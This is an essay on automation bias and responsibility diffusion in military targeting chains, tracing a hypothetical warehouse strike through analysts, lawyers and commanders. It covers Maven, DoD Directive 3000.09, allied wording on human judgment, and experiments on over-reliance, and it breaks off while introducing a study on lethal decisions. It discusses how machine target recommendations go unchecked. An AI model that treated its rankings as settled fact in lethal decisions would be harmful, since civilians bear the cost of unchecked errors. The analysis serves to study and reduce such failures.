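# Responsibility diffusion and automation bias in military decision chains

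## Who decides what in a military chain, and where the machine sits

Armed forces use software to sort intelligence, rank possible targets and propose ways of striking them. As a rule, a person still approves the strike, after analysts, targeting staff, lawyers and the crew that will fire have handled the proposal. Two psychological mechanisms, automation bias and responsibility diffusion, can weaken the checks these people make. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy and the available evidence justify. Responsibility diffusion means that each person feels less duty or makes less effort when others share the task. Both could help explain why five people might pass a recommendation without any of them testing it.

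Everyone in a military chain can pass a recommendation along without testing it. Suppose software identifies a warehouse as an enemy rocket store and proposes it as a target. An analyst confirms that the proposal agrees with the intelligence database. A targeting officer finds the paperwork complete. A lawyer advises that a rocket store is a lawful target, a commander judges that destroying it would serve the campaign, and a missile crew verifies that the coordinates match the order. All five have done real work, but none has found out whether the rockets are still there. To test the recommendation, one of them would have to compare it with evidence from another source.

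### The terms

A decision chain is the ordered set of people and systems an output passes through before anyone uses force or holds it back. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House order on AI in the American security agencies, describes the chain of command as a line of designated individuals who exercise authority, direction and control. The decision chain also includes the database, the software, the lawyer who advises but commands nobody, and the engineers who keep the system running.

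A decision-support system is software that sorts data or recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that armed forces have used such tools for decades. Older tools follow fixed rules, such as calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always give the same answer for the same input. Newer ones find statistical patterns in large datasets, and how they get from input to output is often hard to follow. An officer can check the range calculation by hand but has no comparable way to check a ranking of four hundred buildings. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang also question the word "support", because it presupposes that the software helps, when in some uses it seems to diminish the human role.

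Authority is the formal power to approve, stop or carry out an action. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. A commander normally has both. An engineer who sets the threshold at which the software flags a building has no authority over strikes, yet the setting influences hundreds of them.

People often confuse automation bias, responsibility diffusion and unclear accountability because all three can accompany the same event, a bad recommendation that nobody stopped. Changing one condition at a time distinguishes them. An analyst who works alone with the software, with no colleagues before or after her, shows automation bias if she accepts outputs that the evidence on her desk contradicts. If a human colleague writes the recommendation instead, and she reads it less carefully because a lawyer and a commander will also look at it, that is responsibility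 diffusion. Accountability is unclear when a strike was wrong and nobody can establish who has to answer for it. This can happen even when everyone checked carefully, and a chain that ends in one plainly accountable commander can still consist of people who checked nothing.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, no alert appears about a clinic beside the warehouse, so nobody looks for one. A commission error is following a wrong output despite available evidence against it, as when the analyst confirms the rocket store even though last week's photograph shows delivery vans and a shop sign. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output when following it was right. In war, this can lead to as many deaths as misplaced trust.

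Psychology is only one possible explanation of a bad strike. If the database is wrong and the analyst has nothing else to go on, her reliance on it is reasonable and the fault lies in the data. An analyst who has orders to clear a list by morning, or who has inherited two colleagues' work after a staffing cut, may skip a check she knows is necessary. These cases all look the same from outside because in each one someone accepted a wrong output.

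### One planned strike, from record to launch

Joint Publication 3-60, the US services' shared doctrine on targeting, describes a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance. The staff develop and prioritise targets, and planners work out which weapons could produce the effect the commander wants. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and the staff assess the result. Air forces run a parallel cycle that ends in a daily order assigning aircraft to missions. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the planning time for this air cycle as 72 hours, which in principle leaves time to check a planned strike.

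The warehouse enters this process as a database record. An analyst earlier gave it an identifying number, coordinates and a function, "rocket storage", based on reports that may now be years old. When the commander's objectives call for attacks on the enemy's rockets, a search of the database returns the warehouse. An intelligence analyst assembles a target folder on it, and an imagery specialist examines recent satellite pictures and describes what is there.

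Two checks follow, which American doctrine keeps separate. In vetting, intelligence staff assess whether the evidence supports the target's identity, location and function. In validation, targeting staff and lawyers assess whether striking it would serve the commander's guidance and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when forces may fire. Target validation in the wider sense covers both checks, that a proposed target matches its description in the record and that attacking it would be lawful. The legal check depends on the factual one, so advice that a building is a lawful target because it stores rockets is only as reliable as the finding that it stores rockets.

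Planners then choose a munition and an aim point and use the same folder to estimate the harm to civilians nearby. If the folder wrongly lists the building next door as empty, the estimate of civilian deaths will be too low, however careful the calculation. The commander receives the warehouse as one nomination among many, perhaps as a single slide, and approves it. An order goes to a ship, where the crew loads coordinates, a route and a launch time into a cruise missile without ever seeing the warehouse.

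Information is lost along the way. The imagery specialist may have written that the building was probably in military use, that the vehicles outside were consistent with this, and that the last clear activity was in the spring. The folder labels it "rocket storage facility". The slide shows a name, a number and a photograph with a cross on it. The American organisation theorists March and Simon called this "uncertainty absorption", the loss of doubts and evidence as a conclusion is summarised and passed up the hierarchy. Nobody in the example has lied or been careless, because each person's job was to summarise. But the commander cannot tell a target supported by twelve independent reports from one that rests on a single old report.

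A shared-source miss is an error that every checker misses because all rely on the same faulty data or output. For example, when all of them work from the same mistaken entry, the specialist looks for a warehouse at the recorded coordinates and finds one, the lawyer applies the law to the recorded function, and the crew verifies the recorded position. Each match makes the record look sounder to the next person. The strike at Minab in the 2026 Iran war, which a later section reconstructs, shows that the problem matters in practice.

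The table shows a typical division of labour for such a strike, though real staffs vary. In a small cell one officer may fill two of these posts, while in a large headquarters a dozen people may share one.

| Role | May decide | Sees | Takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | What goes into the target folder, and whether to raise a doubt | Database entries, reports, the software's rankings | That old entries still hold, and that the ranking rests on relevant data |
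| Imagery specialist | How to describe a picture, and with what confidence | Satellite and drone images, often with labels from software | The recorded function of a building whose inside no picture shows |
| Targeting officer | Whether to nominate the target, and which weapon to propose | The finished folder, the estimate of civilian harm, the list of protected sites | The identification, and the completeness of the list |
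| Lawyer | Nothing about the strike itself; advises whether it would be lawful | The folder, the harm estimate, the rules of engagement | The facts to which the law applies |
| Commander | Whether to approve, delay or refuse | A summary, a recommendation, the staff's advice | That someone on the staff has tested the facts |
| Operator | Whether to carry out the order, or halt on seeing something plainly wrong | Coordinates and timing, sometimes a live sensor picture | Everything that made the place a target |
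| System maintainer | When to patch the software or take it offline | Logs, data feeds, error reports | That data which arrives on time is also correct |
| Vendor | Within its contract, the training data, the ranking method and the screen design | Test results and users' complaints, seldom the live targets | That users will verify an output before they act on it |

In this chain, people with more direct information tend to have less authority. The imagery specialist has looked at the building but cannot approve or cancel anything, while the commander, who can do both, has only a summary. The vendor knows most about how the ranking can go wrong and has the least say over its use. American policy is intended to keep it that way. The White House has told agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable,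 degrade or materially alter a system on which forces depend. A company that discovers a fault can report it and offer a repair, but it cannot stop the strikes its software is helping to plan.

Coalitions lengthen the chain further. An article on The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, opens with an officer who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's software. Intelligence staff from the allied country, none of whom the officer has met, spent sixteen hours building up the picture of daily life around the target. The officer's own lawyer has thirty seconds. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The scene is a teaching device, not a documented event, though its author claims first-hand experience of such rooms. It fairly illustrates how sixteen hours of other people's work can be reduced to a score and a brief decision by the time it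 reaches the person with authority. The score is also easy to misread. It normally reflects the weight a model assigns to its answer, given the data it has. It does not show whether those data were current, and it is not a 94 per cent chance that the strike is lawful.

### Air defence

The small crew defending against an incoming missile has no time to assemble a target folder. Radar detects an object, software classifies it and projects its path, and the crew has minutes at best, often seconds, to decide whether to fire. In the 1980s the United States deployed two such systems, the land-based Patriot and the ship-borne Aegis. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that both had rule-based software that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on.

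In the planned strike, the machine produces its output early, and people still have to act on it before a weapon is fired. An air-defence battery in automatic mode launches the interceptor itself. The crew's role is to choose the mode beforehand and interrupt an engagement that looks wrong, and no lawyer reviews the individual shot. Any review took place months or years earlier, when engineers wrote the rules for telling a missile from an airliner and commanders decided when crews could use automatic mode.

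People usually describe this difference as one between a human "in the loop", who must approve each engagement, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and may intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the choice between them is often a matter of policy rather than engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, operators in the field had to make the final decision on each target.

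Three people at consoles are less likely than the staff of a large headquarters to assume that someone else has checked. Automation bias is probably the greater risk for them, since the radar picture and the software's classification may be their only evidence. The harms from wrongly trusting and wrongly doubting the software are also closer to equal for the crew. They may lose the ship if they wrongly doubt a missile warning, whereas a targeting staff that wrongly doubts the warehouse target loses a day.

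### Where Maven sits

Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support system, belongs at the planning end of the chain. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use it as their model for a whole class of software. They write that such systems combine sensor reports, imagery, the positions of friendly units, weather, supply data and sometimes social-media posts in one continually updated store, then use it to generate suggestions for a particular user. An officer directing artillery and missiles for an army corps might get a list of likely threats, an order of priority, and the units best able to attack each one. Users can build their own displays and workflows. Once someone has decided, the software can write the target message in the right format and send it to the firing unit.

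A system like that is involved in nearly every row of the table. It helps the analyst find the warehouse, the targeting officer pair it with a weapon, the commander compare it with other targets and the operator receive the order. Staff no longer copy coordinates by hand from one system into another, so they have fewer chances to enter a wrong digit. But the people along the chain now look at views of the same data store, so an error in it reaches all of them at the same time. They also lose the occasional chance to notice, while retyping an entry, that it makes no sense.

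Maven spread quickly. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, in a test that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations for a region or function) had licences. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender are broadly comparable in that they also combine many sources of intelligence to support military decisions, though they differ considerably from Maven and from one another.

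Most discussions of Maven mention that in 2022 about 20 people in the corps did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute this comparison to a 2024 analysis by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research centre that also published their paper. They are well informed because they had direct access to the system, but they are not quite disinterested, since they argue for spreading such software to other military work.

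The figure suggests a hundredfold cut in staff, but it does not show whether the 20 people picked wrong targets more or less often than the 2,000. Sensors, networks and guided weapons all improved in the nineteen years between the two teams, so the software cannot explain the whole reduction. The effect on checking depends mostly on what the other 1,980 people were doing, which the ratio does not show. Little scrutiny was lost if they mostly moved data from one system to another, but a great deal was lost if a few hundred of them were analysts who knew particular towns and might have recognised a mistake.

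In a March 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper offered the standard reassurance: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also praised AI tools for turning hours or days of work into seconds. His reassurance concerns who acts last, and a human also acted last in the warehouse example.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main public American rule on machines and force is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Its central provision requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon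 engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The phrase comes with more concrete duties. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The operator's display must be easy to understand, give feedback on the state of the system and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and comply with the law of war. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts and from three before fielding.

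The department exempts some operator-supervised systems from this senior approval, an exception that closely fits air defence. The systems must protect bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that are time-critical or overwhelming in number, and they may target only objects, not people. The exception waives only the special review, so the testing and design requirements still apply.

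The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs American legislators, explains that "human judgment" requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not require manual control of the weapon or a human in the loop. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, and a review every year after that, to keep up with what AI systems can do. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put the deadline in early September. As of early October 2026 no revised directive appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the latest one the public can read. The same order called for a policy on the use of AI in national security systems generally and for a classified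 annex, both within 90 days. Either could include rules for decision-support systems, but the public would not see any rules placed in the annex.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would offset the risk if a quick revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Two days before the letter, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill would impose a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI that stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's text is a recommendation and not yet law.

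### British and NATO wording

America's allies use different wording. The British defence ministry's rulebook on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". An earlier British policy paper calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that clear human responsibility shall apply. The Cove compares these phrases and describes them as closely related.

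The phrases differ in scope and wording. The American phrase comes from a directive about weapons, whereas the British and NATO texts cover AI in defence generally and so apply more easily to a program that ranks targets. "Oversight" suggests watching a process and being ready to step in, while "judgment" suggests forming a view of the particular case. A commander who approves forty targets from a list, and could have removed any of them, has arguably exercised oversight of the list but may not have exercised judgment about each target.

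The formulas are still more alike than different. Each relies mainly on the word "appropriate" or "context-appropriate", and none specifies what the person must look at. NATO's wording is nearly the same as that of the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which ask personnel for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" while they remain responsible for the AI they use. The Cove finds the common ground in the law of armed conflict, both in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and in custom. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The United States has never ratified the protocol, so these rules bind American forces as customary law.

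The differences can quickly become a practical problem for an officer in a coalition. In The Cove's scene, the officer asks the lawyer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and the lawyer pauses for two seconds before answering.

### What "human judgment" leaves open

The American directive may not apply to decision-support systems. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to include software that ranks targets for a staff and fires nothing. If so, the directive does not bind the makers of that software to its requirements for realistic testing, readable displays and auditable data, all of which would help someone check a ranked list. Other rules still apply. The law of war governs an attack regardless of how the target was found, targeting doctrine requires vetting and validation, and the AI principles of 2020 cover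 AI capabilities in general. However, the most detailed public rules on autonomy concern weapons rather than decision-support software.

Under the directive, a weapon with only semi-autonomous modes needs no senior review. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target, regardless of what the operator knew at the time. If an officer glances at a machine-made ranking and picks the warehouse at the top, the missile counts as semi-autonomous and the review does not apply, even though software did most of the selecting.

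A requirement for human judgment matters for a fully autonomous weapon because, without it, there might be no person present at the decisive point. A decision-support system only recommends, so a person is always involved, and clicking to approve satisfies the requirement if it is read literally. A stricter reading, along the lines of the Congressional Research Service's account, could require someone to assess the circumstances of the attack. But the directive does not translate that into duties for staff working through a list of targets. It does not specify whether the commander may rely on the summary or somebody senior must open the image, whether anyone must consult a source that the software did not use, how old the record may be, or, if five people share the process, which of them must make the judgment.

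The Arms Control Association observed that the 2023 revision again did not clarify "appropriate levels", an omission that was deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. That is sensible up to a point, since a standard that suited a 72-hour air plan would be too slow for a Patriot crew. But while the amount of checking can vary with circumstances, the matters to check stay much the same across headquarters, at least for a planned strike on a fixed building. A directive could name them without restricting anyone in an emergency.

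A judgment can also become outdated between approval and attack. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. Someone exercised judgment about the formation, but it is uncertain whether that judgment covers each tank the swarm might now attack individually. Target lists have the same weakness over longer periods, since an approval given this morning may rely on information that is several years old.

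*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes to address the gap by treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system. This would remove the exclusion, and it could extend the directive's rules on testing and auditable data to programs such as Maven. But the category would be very wide, since a good deal of ordinary intelligence software also feeds the choice of targets. The formula about appropriate levels of human judgment would cover one more system without settling who in the chain has to look at what, so the officer with the warehouse on the screen would know no better than before what it required of them.

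## How one person comes to over-rely on a machine recommendation

People usually come to over-rely on a machine without deciding to trust it. An analyst who opens a target nomination sees "rocket storage" beside a set of coordinates before she has considered what might be there. Mosier and Skitka, two American psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s, described automation bias as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to treat the machine's output as though somebody had already done the searching.

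### From the output to the missed evidence

In the warehouse example, the software nominates the building with a label and a rank. Without the software, the analyst would have had to study the imagery, read the old reports and work out what the building was for. Because the label already gives her an answer, she does less of this work, or does it afterwards and looks mainly for agreement. Her attention moves to other tasks, such as the next nomination or a question from the commander. The folder also contains last week's photograph of delivery vans and a shop sign. She may never open the photograph, or she may explain it away because rocket crews have been known to use civilian vans.

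Both endings leave the same approval in the log, but her attention lapsed if she never opened the photograph, whereas if she explained it away, she saw the evidence and gave it too little weight. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments that show a case in between, in which some people looked at the reading that contradicted the machine but followed the machine anyway, apparently without taking the reading in. They argued that attention underlies omission errors, commission errors and the older problem of complacency, which means poor monitoring of a machine that usually works.

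### The flight-simulator experiment

The best-known test of these ideas is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were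 always right.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six of them it stayed silent, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without an aid missed 0.18. The aided group therefore noticed 59 per cent of these events and the unaided group 97 per cent. (Skitka gives 65 per cent for the aided group in her discussion, which does not match her own average. Parasuraman and Manzey use 59.) On the other six events the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Almost a quarter followed it all six times.

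These results are unusually clear evidence of bias because the students knew that the gauges on the same screen were perfectly accurate. They had no good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted the gauges.

The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, and students without it to 83.68. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that people without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. The aid was right on 88 events, so the aided students scored almost exactly what they would have scored by always following it, although they could have scored 100 by using the gauges. An armed force that looked only at average performance would buy such an aid and would have a reasonable case for doing so.

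The students followed the aid against instruments they knew to be perfect, even though they underrated it. They thought it caught about 81 per cent of events and gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure for both was 94. Over-reliance therefore does not require an exaggerated belief in the machine. Belief did matter somewhat, since students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors.

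Skitka also asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This looks like responsibility diffusion between a person and a machine. But the students answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining mistakes they had already noticed.

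The results gave little support to the idea, part of the usual account, that an aid frees attention for other work. The aided students watched the gauges less, but they steered no better than the unaided group and rated the task as equally difficult.

Skitka gave other students written scenarios to find out whether people overlook contrary evidence or see it and discount it. In one, 70 students imagined flying an airliner whose computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 students, gave an average of −0.01. People mostly followed the source described as more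 reliable, and Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check.

The conclusion is plausible, although the scenarios removed most of what makes checking hard. Participants had no joystick to operate and no time limit, and the question itself included the contrary reading. Some individuals also consistently favoured the computer or the gauges, which the averages did not show. Still, if the finding carries over, the analyst would probably have given the photograph appropriate weight had it appeared next to the label.

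### When deferring is the better bet

Few analysts have a perfect gauge to consult. Their own judgment is often more fallible than the machine, so deferring to the machine can be reasonable in each individual case.

Suppose an analyst and a machine each classify buildings as rocket stores or not. The machine is right 95 per cent of the time and the analyst 85 per cent, whether or not the building is a rocket store. Their errors are independent, so the analyst is no more likely to misjudge a building that the machine gets wrong than one it gets right. If half of 20,000 buildings are rocket stores, the machine flags 10,000, and the analyst, working separately, agrees with some of those flags and objects to others.

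| Flagged buildings | Really a rocket store | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst agrees | 8,075 | 75 | 8,150 |
| Analyst objects | 1,425 | 425 | 1,850 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

When she objects, the machine is right in 1,425 of 1,850 cases, or about 77 per cent. The same figure holds for all their disagreements, including those over buildings the machine did not flag. The probability that the machine is right and she is wrong is 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425, and the probability of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. They therefore disagree with probability 0.185, and the machine's share of correct answers in those disagreements is 0.1425 / 0.185, or about 0.77.

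An analyst who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore always defer to the machine, since that makes her 95 per cent accurate, compared with 85 per cent if she insists on her own view. But if she always defers, all 500 false flags go forward, including the 425 she had correctly doubted. Each decision to defer was sensible, but together they mean that the strikes would have been the same without her.

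The answer can change if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If her objection blocks the strike, she prevents 425 wrongful strikes and loses 1,425 real targets, or about 3.4 targets for each wrongful strike prevented. Blocking is better if a wrongful strike is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a missed target, and deferring is better if it is less. Few officers would say that destroying an occupied clinic is only three times as bad as leaving one rocket store standing for another day. For an air-defence crew, missing a real target may be the worse mistake. If the machine reports no missile and an operator believes there is one, she has a 23 per cent chance of being right, which may be enough to justify firing when a ship is at stake.

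The calculation also depends on how common real targets are. If only one building in ten is a rocket store and both accuracies stay the same, the machine flags 2,800 of the 20,000 buildings. The analyst objects to 1,050 of them and is right about 765, or 73 per cent. The machine is still 95 per cent accurate, but she should now trust her own objection even if the two mistakes are equally bad. She therefore cannot decide whether to defer from the vendor's accuracy figure alone.

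On a planned strike, she can usually look for more evidence before deciding whether to strike or refuse. In the first example, the 1,850 buildings she objects to contain 425 of the machine's 500 false flags, while the 8,150 she agrees with contain only 75. Her objections are therefore an easy way to narrow the search for the machine's errors, provided that she forms her view before seeing the label or at least independently of it. If the label shapes her view, she will never raise many of those objections. The figures also don't hold if she and the machine rely on the same faulty record, a problem covered in a later section.

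### Reliability, workload and expertise

Checking becomes less rewarding as a machine improves. An analyst who has checked two hundred outputs and found no errors has learned that checking is a waste of time. A systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

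A more accurate machine can be safer even if its user checks it less carefully. Suppose one machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and its user catches 80 of them, while a better machine makes 10 errors and its user, who has become complacent, catches two. Twenty errors get through with the first machine and eight with the second, even though the second user catches a much smaller share of the machine's errors. The danger is greatest when the machine's accuracy drops suddenly, for instance because the enemy has changed tactics, and users keep checking only as much as they did when it was accurate.

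A heavy workload also makes over-reliance more likely. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A person whose only job is to watch the machine tends to watch it adequately, but few people on a targeting staff have only that job, and fewer do after a staffing cut. Recommendations that arrive quickly add to the load. A later section examines experiments on time pressure.

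Expertise offers only limited protection. The same review found automation bias in both novices and experts. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong software suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the inexperienced were the most likely to follow them. Mosier and colleagues, however, found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. One possible reason for the difference is that experts know enough to recognise a bad suggestion, but long experience with a reliable system gives them less reason to check when it gives no alert.

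### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports the largest experiment on these questions in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city-dwellers.

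Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or wholly obscured and time was limited to ten or seven seconds. In each round they gave an answer and then usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Participants could then keep or switch their answer.

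Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their AI background, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. In their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little about it trust it too readily, and those who know it well can judge when to rely on it.

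However, switching is a poor measure of error. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right, so a participant who switched may have been correcting a mistake. Participants also did not know that the advice was random. It is reasonable for someone who has seven seconds to look at a blurred picture to switch when told that an extensively tested system disagrees. The curve shows how willing people are to take advice, but switching alone cannot establish that its low starting point is "aversion" or that its peak is "bias".

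The effect is also small, and the statistical models account for only one or two per cent of the variation in switching. The middle of the curve is fairly secure, but the drop at the expert end is based on few people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to nearly 0.9.

Much of the other behaviour was sensible. Participants who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. As in the 95/85 example, taking advice makes more sense the weaker a person's own judgment is. Participants also switched slightly more in the harder rounds.

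Participants also switched more often when they were told that the adviser, human or machine, had undergone extensive testing. A well-tested human persuaded them most, but among advisers still in training they preferred the AI. People whose general trust in AI was below the median hardly responded to the information about testing, which suggests that a reliability statement mainly influences those already inclined to believe it. Participants were told about the adviser's training only in general terms and saw no number attached to any single answer, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a score such as 0.94 beside an individual target.

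### West Point cadets and matched civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, where one of the three authors works. They emailed all 529 cadets in a required international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

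The cadets switched less often than the civilians. The paper's descriptive tables show switching rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets' rate is roughly 40 to 45 per cent lower. According to the figures in the text, the cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, whereas this made almost no difference for the civilians.

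To measure errors directly, Kahn and colleagues looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to a right AI answer ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
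| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all rounds counted, including those in which the error could not occur. For example, nobody can follow wrong advice when the advice is right. The last row comes from a separate model that covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. It is the better estimate of how often people follow wrong advice from a machine. On either measure, the cadets did so less than half as often.

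The aversion figures are much less informative, because the table seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer, but the totals suggest otherwise. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, or 3,510 in all, and about 45 per cent of rounds carried AI advice. That gives roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, very close to the 1,592 in the table, and the same calculation works for the cadets. If the table does include rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept her answer after the AI confirmed it would count as averse. The table then cannot support the paper's conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

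The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. They were more skilled at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the civilians, which is barely better than chance. Practice scores did not predict errors in the statistical model, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also knew more about AI and, on balance, disagreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the civilians on balance agreed. Military training could have produced some of these differences, but so could the selection of who goes to West Point or who volunteers for a survey. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI a common topic, while the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because the aircraft task did not change, but acknowledge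 that they cannot prove training was the cause.

The task was also far simpler than most military work. Each participant worked alone, looking at a drawing of an aircraft, with no colleagues acting before or after them and no consequences for a wrong answer. Participants had to answer before receiving advice, which protects independent judgment; people who open a ready-made nomination lack that protection. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of error under favourable conditions.

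### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) describes two experiments in which participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in ambiguous images, with advice from a robot. The experiments addressed the possibility that people defer in such studies because nothing is at stake. According to *Study*, a statement from the researchers' university, UC Merced, participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The researchers urged them to treat the simulation as real and to avoid killing innocent people by mistake.

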